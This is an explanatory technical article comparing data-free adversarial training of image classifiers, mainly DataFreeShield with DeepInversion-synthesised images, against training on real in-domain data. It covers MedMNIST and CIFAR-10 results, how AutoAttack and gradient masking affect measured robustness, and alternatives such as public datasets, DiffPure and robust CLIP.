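# How close data-free adversarial training comes to training on real in-domain data

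## What is being compared, and how is closeness measured?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. It requires many images, normally the ones the classifier was first trained on. The classifier's owner may be unable to share them. For example, a hospital might publish the weights of a network that sorts blood cells but have to keep its patients' slides private. Anyone who wants a robust version of that network must then train on a public dataset from another field or on synthetic images. How much robustness these substitutes yield compared with the real images has to be tested, and the result depends considerably on which attack is used and which baseline the score is divided by.

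### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For an image *x* that the classifier labels correctly, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as another valid image, within a distance ε of *x*, for which a wrong class has the highest score. The distance limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers usually measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by at most 8, a change that people generally can't see. A less common measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels strongly if the rest stay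 almost the same.

Ordinary training picks the network's parameters θ so as to minimise an average loss *L*, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big)$$

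Training minimizes the average loss on the worst nearby version of each image. In the formula, the inner maximum is the largest loss that any change δ in the allowed set *S* can produce for an image *x* with correct label *y*. The symbol 𝔼 averages this loss over images drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with an attack. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the following update:

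$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function sgn keeps only this direction, so each step moves every pixel value by α towards a higher loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the edge of the budget. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method, and ten steps make PGD-10. *DataFreeShield* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which has the most direct comparison of real and synthetic training images, generated its training attacks with PGD-10 and a step of ε/4. Ten steps of that size are enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Training alternates between attacking a batch of images using the current parameters and updating the parameters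 to reduce the loss on the attacked batch.

To test whether such a rough search is good enough, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse examples. The conjecture has worked well for training but has needed correction as a guide to testing, for reasons explained below.

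Making a model robust lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat, and even training on real data makes it only partly robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Their accuracy ranges from 82% to 94% on unaltered images and from 27% to 64% under attack. The accuracy under attack that a substitute for the real data has to match is therefore well below 100%.

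### Where the training images come from

The distribution 𝒟 in the formula is where the choice of data enters. Four conditions matter here.

The original data, also called in-domain data, are the real images used to train the given classifier. Lee and colleagues treat adversarial training on these images as the upper bound for any method that cannot use them.

Out-of-domain public data are real images from a different domain, such as CIFAR-10 photographs used to train a blood-cell classifier. The photographs' own labels can't be used, because classes such as "truck" don't correspond to any type of blood cell. Instead, the output probabilities of the given classifier, which the literature calls the teacher, replace *y* as the target for each photograph.

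Classifier-derived images come from the trained classifier alone. One starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels, or the weights of an image generator, until the classifier assigns the image to a chosen class and the image matches other traces of the training data in the network. Training on these images is strictly data-free because it requires no access to real images.

Synthetic images can also come from a generator trained on real in-domain images. Some of the best robustness on record comes from training on such images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports experiments with up to 50 million synthetic images, and gives 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the standard recipe it builds on. Results like this are sometimes evidence that synthetic images can teach robustness, but they don't show that the private data are unnecessary,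 because the generator was trained on them.

Some methods fall into more than one category. In *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025), a trained classifier steers a general text-to-image model towards images resembling the classifier's training set. This uses none of the original images, but the text-to-image model learned from a vast number of other real images. Those images probably already cover the domain of a classifier of everyday objects, but they are likely to help less with one that sorts kidney cells.

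Lee and colleagues cite privacy, security and ownership as reasons why a trained network may be available when its original training data is not. Medical and biometric images identify people or reveal their health, and a company may regard its dataset as the valuable part of its product. The holders of such data can still publish a network's weights without releasing the images, though the weights may leak something about them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) withheld data for this kind of reason in *MedMNIST v2*. For one set of adrenal glands, they published the three-dimensional shapes but kept back the CT scans, citing patient privacy.

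### The test sets

The experiments only simulate this situation. All the datasets are public, and the researchers withhold them from the data-free method but use them to train the real-data baseline and to test both, because the gap couldn't be measured otherwise.

Three of the datasets hold natural images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is similar but has 100 classes, with fewer training images for each. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

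The medical images come from eight subsets of MedMNIST v2, a collection of biomedical images from many sources that Yang and colleagues shrank to 28 by 28 pixels.

| Subset | What the images show | Colour | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Kidney cortex cells, microscope | Grey | 8 | 165,466 | 47,280 |
| Blood | Single blood cells, microscope | Colour | 8 | 11,959 | 3,421 |
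| Path | Stained colon tissue | Colour | 9 | 89,996 | 7,180 |
| Derma | Pigmented skin lesions | Colour | 7 | 7,007 | 2,005 |
| OCT | Cross-sections of the retina | Grey | 4 | 97,477 | 1,000 |
| OrganA | Abdominal organs in CT, axial view | Grey | 11 | 34,581 | 17,778 |
| OrganC | The same, coronal view | Grey | 11 | 13,000 | 8,268 |
| OrganS | The same, sagittal view | Grey | 11 | 13,940 | 8,829 |

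The three Organ sets come from the same CT scans and differ only in slice direction, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unrelated datasets. Path's test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images, so even a model trained on the original data faces some shift. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) examines leakage between Derma's training, validation and test parts and offers a corrected version, and *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy of Pigmented Skin Lesions With CNNs* (2025) notes criticism of Derma's class imbalance. Leakage probably inflates results for training on the original images more than for training on substitutes, since only the former uses the leaked images directly.

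Lee and colleagues also used images much smaller than those in clinical practice. They worked at 28 by 28 pixels, whereas the Derma images were originally 600 by 450. MedMNIST is now available at up to 224 by 224, according to *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025).

### Robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is either exact or too high, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and weaker attacks tend to miss more of them.

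PGD-10 can be weak in just this way. Croce and Hein trace its failures partly to the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and partly to the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximises. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*, *z*ᵢ the corresponding raw score and *y* the correct class, the gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

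When the model is extremely confident, *p*ᵧ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so each term of the gradient is close to 0 and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a thousand would cause this without changing any of its decisions. The model would be as easy to break as before, but it would appear robust when tested with PGD.

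This is a case of gradient masking, in which the model gives an attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Using attacks designed to get around it, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training was not among the seven.

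However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) shows that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, sometimes produces models with far higher accuracy under PGD than under stronger attacks, and attributes the gap to unintentional masking. The same gap can appear when models are trained on synthetic images. One network that Lee and colleagues trained on them with a standard loss kept 46.38% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.12% under the stronger test.

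That stronger test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks with fixed settings so that careless tuning cannot weaken it. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masked gradients do not impede it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

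One published CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 89.48% of the test images under the cross-entropy attack and none under the attack with the other loss. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models.

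Researchers can also look for symptoms of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list several: gradient-free attacks succeed where gradient attacks fail, single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones, or attacks with no limit on perturbation size still fail on some images. Any of these suggests masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model with none of these symptoms can still have masked gradients, so the checklist can supplement AutoAttack but not replace it.

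### The share recovered

The simplest measure of closeness is the share recovered, which is the robust accuracy of the substitute method divided by that of adversarial training on the original data. The ratio means little unless both figures come from the same network design, budget and attack.

Even then, the ratio depends on how good the real-data baseline is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on the original data gives 60% robust accuracy and data-free training gives 45%, so the share recovered is 75%. If a better training recipe raised the real-data figure to 75%, the share recovered would fall to 60% with no change in the data-free model. The result of one particular run on the original data is therefore not strictly an "upper bound".

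The distortion is worse at the other end of the scale, where a model that ignores its input can have higher robust accuracy than a useful one. If a model always outputs the most common class, no attack can change its output, so its robust and clean accuracy both equal that class's share of the test images. If that share is 30%, the model has 30% robust accuracy, while an ordinary undefended network usually ends up near 0% under AutoAttack at the budgets in question.

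In the same invented example, then, the first 30 points require no learning whatever. Real-data training gains another 30 points over the constant predictor, and data-free training gains 15:

$$\frac{45}{60} = 75\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{45-30}{60-30} = 50\%$$

Both figures are correct. The 75% is the share of robust accuracy recovered, while the 50% counts only the accuracy that training on the real images adds to a constant guess. The two shares are nearly equal when a dataset has many balanced classes, because a constant guess is then right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. They differ more on imbalanced medical data. In a set of moles and melanomas that *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes, a model that always guesses "mole" is right almost nine times in ten.

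Constant predictors also occur in practice. When Lee and colleagues set the weights in their training loss to extreme values, some networks had clean and robust accuracy of exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10, or 19.59% on SVHN, where the digits are not equally common. Identical or nearly identical clean and robust accuracy is a reason to check the class frequencies before crediting a model with any robustness.

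## Why not train on another public dataset?

Before they built a data-free method, Lee and colleagues tried replacing the unavailable private images with public ones, millions of which are free to download. On medical images, this mostly failed. Researchers working on natural images have had better results, but their public images closely resembled the originals, and they nearly always kept the originals in the training set too.

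### The cross-dataset experiment

Lee and colleagues started with ordinary classifiers for four MedMNIST datasets: Tissue, Blood, Path and Organ. Each was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They treated each classifier's original training data as unavailable and continued training the classifier adversarially on each of the other datasets and on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran the same training on the original data.

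With the original classifier's outputs in place of labels, they minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

Here *T* is the original classifier, *S* is the copy being trained, *x* is a substitute image and *x′* is the same image after an attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of class probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Training therefore pushes *S* to assign *x′* the same class probabilities that *T* assigns *x*.

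Lee and colleagues then attacked the medical test images with PGD-10 at 8/255. Only the classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset were strongly robust. A few mismatched pairs, such as Path with Tissue, gave minor robustness, and training on CIFAR-10 also gave poor results. In their conference slides, they summarize the mismatched combinations as "Little to no robustness!" Since PGD-10 is a weak attack, the true robustness may be even lower.

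They also tested CIFAR-10 as a substitute on more of the medical datasets, this time under AutoAttack. The table gives ResNet-18 results in per cent. The first two columns show clean accuracy before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the next two compare robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Subset | Clean, original classifier | Clean, after CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, original data | Share recovered |
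|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 67.62 | 22.04 | 0.00 | 34.25 | 0 |
| Blood | 95.53 | 9.09† | 0.00 | 70.36 | 0 |
| Path | 92.19 | 13.30† | 0.00 | 49.35 | 0 |
| Derma | 74.61 | 67.48 | 42.39 | 63.01 | 67 |
| OrganA | 93.75 | 86.79 | 30.28 | 80.75 | 37 |
| OrganC | 90.74 | 79.41 | 36.53 | 80.55 | 45 |
| OrganS | 78.75 | 68.82 | 15.41 | 61.95 | 25 |

The dagger marks runs that Lee and colleagues list as not having converged, meaning that training never settled on a working model. The zeros for Blood and Path are therefore weak evidence about how useful CIFAR-10 is as training data, because a different learning rate or schedule might have produced a working classifier. Blood's clean and PGD-10 accuracies are both 9.09%, as they would be for a constant predictor, but a constant predictor would also score 9.09% under AutoAttack. Blood's drop to zero there probably means that the network's outputs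 were numerically broken.

Tissue isn't marked with a dagger, but its classifier also lost most of its clean accuracy. In all three cases, adversarial training on photographs seems to have destroyed the classifier's ability to do its task, and with it any chance of robustness. The Derma and Organ classifiers kept most of their clean accuracy and gained some accuracy under attack.

Results with a larger network, ResNet-50, were broadly similar, with some large differences. CIFAR-10 training reached 8.64% on Tissue, 43.44% on OrganC and 28.78% on OrganA, but only 4.28% on OrganS and 0.37% on Path, and the Blood run again failed to converge. Lee and colleagues report one figure per condition, with no spread over repeated runs, so a gap of a few points between the two networks may be due to chance.

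Derma's 67% is the least trustworthy share. One class dominates that dataset, and networks that Lee and colleagues trained on very different images all have clean accuracy close to 67%, as would be expected if they predicted that class for almost every image.

On OrganC, training on CIFAR-10's photographs reached 36.53%, compared with 24.49% for the best of four older methods of generating synthetic images, which Lee and colleagues adapted from other tasks. Their own synthetic images did better than CIFAR-10 on all seven datasets in the table.

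### What might go wrong

A shortage of images is an unlikely explanation, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about four times as many as Blood and seven times as many as Derma. The cause is more likely to be the content of the images, the targets that the original classifier assigns to them, or how training on them changes the network.

**Adversarial training acts only near the training images.** Its loss is a sum over those images and their altered versions. If the training set contains no blood cell images, no term in the loss covers images close to one.

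Suppose, for example, that a single number, such as the darkness of the nucleus, separates two types of cell. Type A always measures 2, type B always measures 3, and an attacker may shift the measurement by up to 0.4. The original classifier labels a cell A below 2.2 and B above it. It is right about every unaltered cell, but an attacker can change its answer for a type A cell by raising the measurement from 2 to 2.4. Adversarial training on the real cells generates this attack and moves the boundary up until it lies between 2.4 and 2.6, where no permitted shift can carry either type across it.

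If we replace the cells with photographs whose measurements lie between 7 and 9, the original classifier labels all the photographs B. An attacker can lower a photograph's measurement from 7 to 6.6, but the classifier still labels it B, so the loss is already close to zero and the boundary stays at 2.2. The trained model is perfectly robust on photographs, but an attacker can still make it misclassify every type A cell.

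In a real network, unlike in this example, the same parameters shape the output everywhere. When training changes the network near the photographs, it also moves the boundary near the cells, but nothing controls the direction. The move might help the classifier or wreck it, and the table contains cases that look like each. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't distinguish it from the others.

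**The original classifier's outputs may carry little information.** A network that classifies blood cells has to assign a blood cell type even to a photograph of a truck. It might spread such photographs over all eight types or put nearly all of them into one or two. In the second case, a student can reach a low loss by giving the same output for every image. The failed Blood run looks something like this, although the broken AutoAttack figure makes it hard to be sure.

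Lee and colleagues do not report how often the medical classifiers assigned each class to CIFAR-10 images, though this would be easy to count. Imperfect labels mattered surprisingly little in a related experiment on natural images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 531,000 house-number images to SVHN, first with labels guessed by a classifier and then with the true labels. The true labels raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. However, the guesses were mostly right and every image showed a digit, so the experiment did not test images that have no correct label.

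Photographs and microscope slides differ in colour, contrast and texture. Networks like ResNet are sensitive to these differences because their batch-normalisation layers rescale internal signals using averages and variances stored during training. If further training on photographs updates these stored values, the network will later rescale medical images wrongly, even if its other weights have hardly changed. This could explain a good part of the lost clean accuracy. Repeating the CIFAR-10 runs with the stored values frozen would test this, but Lee and colleagues describe no such run.

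Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, come closest to a direct test of image statistics. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the extra SVHN images before using them for adversarial training at 4/255. The gain in robustness shrank steadily as the noise grew, though some remained. Distance between the images therefore matters even when their subject stays the same. But half of every training batch was original SVHN images, which would have protected the network from the collapse seen on Tissue and Blood.

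The results on the medical sets rule out some simple versions of these explanations. Colour doesn't explain which sets failed, since Path is in colour and failed, while the Organ scans are grey and partly succeeded. The number of classes doesn't explain it either, since the Organ sets have the most. All three failures were on microscope images of cells or tissue. Lee and colleagues suggest that OrganC may share features with CIFAR-10, and a CT slice, like a photograph, does at least contain a few large shapes with clear outlines. But this is a guess made after seeing the results, and it is based on seven datasets, three of which come from the same scans.

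### Defences that leave the classifier alone

Another way to use outside data is to clean each incoming image before passing it to the original classifier, whose weights don't change. Lee and colleagues tested three such test-time defences on the medical datasets.

DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures. The defence adds noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) states that this works only if the cleaned images come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. Even then, too much noise can turn an image into one of another class. The approach is strong where the condition holds. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,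 with perturbations of up to 4/255, and claim this is a record for both purification and adversarial training.

*DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) needs no generator. It first trains a detector on an arbitrary dataset to tell attacked images from clean ones, using the raw scores of a classifier for that dataset as input. It then adapts the detector to the new task with unlabelled test images and attacked versions of them. When the detector flags an image, a correction step uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse detail from fine and discards the finest part, where attacks tend to concentrate. Removing too much would make the object unrecognisable, so the method chooses a cut-off for each image.

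On CIFAR-10 the detector found 91.42% of attacked images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 37.37% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But the attacks in that test were designed against the undefended classifier, so an attacker who also knew about the detector and filter might do better. The method is data-free only in the sense that it never uses the training set, because adapting the detector requires real images from the private domain.

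The last defence, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), combines the classifier's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image. It uses no outside data, and its main purpose is to strengthen models that are already robust.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 in per cent, for ResNet-18 and then ResNet-50.

| Subset | DAD | DiffPure | TTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 4.38 / 3.49 | 9.06 / 1.81 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
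| Blood | 0.00 / 0.00 | 8.71 / 13.77 | 8.92† / 0.00 |
| Path | 0.21 / 1.38 | 8.91 / 13.79 | 0.36 / 1.88 |
| Derma | 4.24 / 3.39 | 28.72 / 45.18 | 11.62 / 1.10 |
| OrganA | 19.46 / 13.83 | 35.94 / 42.79 | 25.78 / 17.06 |
| OrganC | 12.57 / 7.84 | 19.00 / 34.38 | 15.98 / 18.63 |
| OrganS | 5.54 / 5.84 | 24.53 / 24.92 | 2.07 / 3.79 |

All of these are far below adversarial training on the original data, with the partial exception of DiffPure on Derma. DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images shows why. Lee and colleagues used a diffusion model prepared for CIFAR-10, and after it processed the Path images, ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell from 92.19% to 19.73%. The diffusion model apparently reconstructed colon tissue as something closer to a photograph. Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023) warn more generally in *DAD++* that a purifier trained on outside images can fail catastrophically with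 a classifier from a shifted domain. Their method extends DAD to cases where the detector is unsure and, like DAD, does not train a purifier.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 may have added less on OrganA than its share recovered suggests. TTE only flips and crops the images, with no further training, yet it gave 25.78% on OrganA with ResNet-18, not far below the 30.28% from CIFAR-10. The ordinary OrganA classifier may therefore have had some resistance to begin with. On OrganC the difference is larger, 36.53% for CIFAR-10 against 15.98% for TTE, so training on CIFAR-10 does seem to have helped there.

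Lee and colleagues adapted DAD's detector on the same test images they used to score it, which they call a possible data leak. This should have raised DAD's scores, but DAD still did badly. Attacking DiffPure is slow, so they scored it on a random sample of up to 2,000 test images per dataset. At that size, chance can move a result by about two percentage points in either direction. The sample may sometimes have been smaller. DiffPure's published clean accuracies are all multiples of 1/512 and mostly not of 1/2,000, and DiffPure's inventors used a sample of 512.

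With these caveats, DiffPure sometimes beat DataFreeShield, Lee and colleagues' own data-free method. On OrganA with ResNet-50, it reached 42.79% against DataFreeShield's 37.42%, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error alone. It also led on Path with ResNet-50, by 13.79% to 12.28%, and on OrganS with ResNet-18, by 24.53% to 24.31%, but these leads could be due to chance. Most of the table still supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that test-time defences have limited use on medical images. The exception is OrganA, where an image cleaner built for photographs of animals and vehicles protected a CT classifier better than synthetic images derived from the classifier itself.

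### Public images that did help

On natural images, extra public data have raised robustness repeatedly. Carmon and colleagues explain why one might expect this. A robust classifier has to keep its answer steady around natural inputs, and training for steadiness requires many images but not necessarily their labels. They calculated the cost in a simple model with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space of *d* dimensions. If *n*₀ labelled examples are enough for fair ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy needs on the order of

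$$n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples, which is far more when *d* is large. Unlabelled examples can make up the difference.

Their procedure, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label the new images, and then runs adversarial training on both sets together. If the last step used only the new images, the procedure would be much the same as the one Lee and colleagues applied with CIFAR-10.

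The table compares several ways of making a CIFAR-10 classifier robust at 8/255. All figures come from PGD variants and related attacks, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.

| Method | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 55.4 |
| Adversarial pre-training | A larger labelled dataset | 57.4 |
| Deng and colleagues | 500,000 from a web search for CIFAR-10 objects | 58.8 |
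| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 selected from 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.5 |

Carmon and colleagues' extra images were about as close to the originals as public data can be. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, and they used a classifier to pick suitable pictures from the rest. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that less careful selection can work too, with uncurated images from the same collection improving on the previous best result by 4%.

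Deng and colleagues used data further from the source. They searched the web for keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes and within hours had a noisy dataset, which they called Cheap-10. Predictions from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched 68% of the Cheap-10 labels, compared with 10% expected from random guessing. The images were thus out of domain by the usual definition, but they still showed birds, ships and trucks. No comparable figure for label agreement exists for photographs and blood cell images.

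Both groups kept the original images in training, which is the main obstacle to applying their results here. Deng and colleagues drew half of each batch from the original data. Training on those images helps the model stay accurate on them and become robust around them, so the outside images only need to add to that. In the private-data case, training has to achieve both accuracy and robustness using only the outside images.

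The theory is closer to that case than the experiments are. In Deng and colleagues' main theorem, the final classifier learns from outside images alone, with labels from a classifier that saw a few originals. The result depends on how far the class centres shift between the two domains:

$$\text{relative shift} = \frac{\max(s_1,\,s_2)}{D}$$

Here *s*₁ is the distance between the first class's centre in the original data and its centre in the outside data, *s*₂ is the same distance for the second class, and *D* is the distance between the two outside centres. If the relative shift is below a constant no larger than 1/4 and further conditions on the spread of the data hold, enough outside images reduce the robust error to 1% or less. If the relative shift is 1/2 or more, the error in the worst case is at least 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

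Suppose the two outside classes lie 4 units apart. A shift of less than 1 unit can be harmless, but at 2 or more the data are no longer guaranteed to help. The coin-toss result is the worst case at that distance, so a distant dataset may do better. The theorem also assumes that the outside data fall into two groups that can stand in for the original classes, and photographs may not contain such groups for a classifier of kidney cells.

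Two of their other results show that the value of outside data doesn't depend only on closeness in this sense. In one construction, the original centres lie at 2ε and −2ε in every dimension and the outside centres at half that distance, and the shifted data give robustness at least as good as the same number of in-domain images. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect similar to that of adversarial training. In the other, the domains lie far apart but the same few features separate the classes in both, as eyes and ears help to distinguish breeds of both cat and dog. One can then identify the useful features from outside images, and the number of labelled originals required grows with the square root of the number of useful features rather than all features. This method still needs the original data for its final step, so it doesn't directly help when those data are gone.

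Carmon and colleagues also calculated how many more images are needed when irrelevant images are mixed with relevant ones. If only a fraction α of the outside images is relevant and the rest are pure noise, the number of relevant images required rises by a factor of 1/α. When α is one tenth, training requires ten times as many relevant images, and therefore a hundred times as many images overall. As α approaches zero, no realistic collection is large enough. Photographs are not pure noise to a medical classifier, but the calculation suggests that selecting relevant images is likely to help much more than downloading additional ones.

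### Robust pretraining and sheer scale

Robustness might also transfer through a network's weights. In adversarial pre-training, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2019, a network first becomes robust on a large labelled dataset and then adapts to the target task. The 57.4% in the table above comes from such a model. A stronger version of PGD, with 1,000 random restarts, reduced it to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set. Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 model scored lower in the same comparison, at 45.8%, though the attacks were not identical. But the adaptation used CIFAR-10 images, and someone with only a trained blood-cell classifier would have no blood-cell images for that step.

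A network trained on enough images of every kind might be robust in domains it never trained on. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate. However, larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a fall of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

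Curation seemed to matter more than volume. DINOv2-G, a model trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, and two models trained on roughly 155 times as many images nearly matched it. The attacks included masks, colour shifts, corruptions and changes of artistic style. Unlike AutoAttack, none of these used the model's gradients or kept within a pixel budget, and the test images were natural ones. The study is therefore weak evidence about small worst-case changes to medical images, and it gives little reason to expect that volume alone would be enough.

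Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images overlaid with geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks of other shapes but not to masks in unfamiliar colours. This is another case in which a change of colour alone undid the benefit of training, although the experiment tested a new attack on familiar images rather than training on a different dataset.

### Robust CLIP on tissue slides

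CLIP offers the most direct attempt at robustness without data from the target domain. Its image encoder and text encoder map pictures and phrases into the same space. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes how to classify an image by writing a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and choosing the class whose phrase lies closest to the image. This zero-shot classification requires no training images of those classes, but ordinary CLIP is as easy to attack as other classifiers.

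Researchers have adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on one public dataset and tested it on others. Mao and colleagues' TeCoA (2023) uses class names as the training signal, and *Robust CLIP* introduced FARE, a version that needs no labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses richer text descriptions, again fine-tuning on a dataset such as ImageNet and testing on unseen ones. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE across ImageNet and 14 other datasets after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Robustness does transfer between datasets, but the main tests limit perturbations to 1/255, one eighth of the limit in Lee and colleagues' medical experiments.

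Robustness transfers less well at a larger attack budget. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, under PGD-10 attacks at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, whose images are also everyday photographs, accuracy under attack was 11.83% for the stronger version of TeCoA, 15.79% for the best fine-tuned model, and 38.14% for a defence that instead altered each image at test time.

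The same comparison includes PCAM, a set of microscope patches of lymph-node tissue with and without tumour. The stronger TeCoA model had 44.13% accuracy under attack on PCAM, nearly four times its CIFAR-10 figure, although PCAM images are much further from its training data. PCAM has two equally common classes, so a constant guess is right half the time, and the model classified only 49.98% of the unaltered patches correctly. Even CLIP before any fine-tuning reached only 52.95% on them. One would expect high robust accuracy from a model that gives nearly the same answer whatever the patch shows, so the result isn't evidence of robustness carrying over to histopathology.

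## How can a classifier be adversarially trained with no data at all?

When no public dataset resembles the private one, the trained classifier is the only remaining source of information about the private images. Lee and colleagues' DataFreeShield first adjusts random noise until the classifier's responses roughly match its responses to the training data, and saves the results as a synthetic dataset. It then adversarially trains a copy of the classifier on that dataset.

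Researchers had already used synthetic images of this kind to compress or copy networks. Adversarial training is harder because it needs more varied images, and because robustness learned on synthetic images has to carry over to real ones. Lee and colleagues vary the images by randomising how they are made, and try to improve how well robustness carries over with a new training loss and a filter on the gradients.

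### From noise to images

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the synthesis procedure, called DeepInversion. It starts with a batch of noise images and gives each an artificial label, which is the class the image should come to represent. Gradient descent then changes the pixels to lower a weighted sum of three losses, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Lee and colleagues used batches of 200 images and took 2,000 steps per batch for natural images and 1,000 for medical ones.

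The class loss is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \hat{y}_c \log f(\hat{x})_c$$

Here *x̂* is the synthetic image, *f*(*x̂*)_c is the probability that the original classifier gives to class *c*, and *ŷ*_c is 1 for the artificial label and 0 for every other class. The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident of the artificial label, so minimizing it recovers the features that raise each class's score. But many images with no visible content also have a low loss.

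The feature loss uses the averages stored in the batch-normalisation layers:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\mu_l^{T}-\mu_l\|_2^2 + \|\sigma_l^{T}-\sigma_l\|_2^2$$

The terms with a *T* are the means and variances stored in the *L* layers, one of each per channel, and they come with the published weights. The other terms describe the current synthetic batch. Suppose one channel in a blood-cell classifier responds to dark, round patches. If its mean over the synthetic batch is well below the stored mean, gradient descent changes the pixels to produce more such patches. Early layers respond to colour and texture and later ones to larger shapes, so the statistics describe the lost dataset at several scales.

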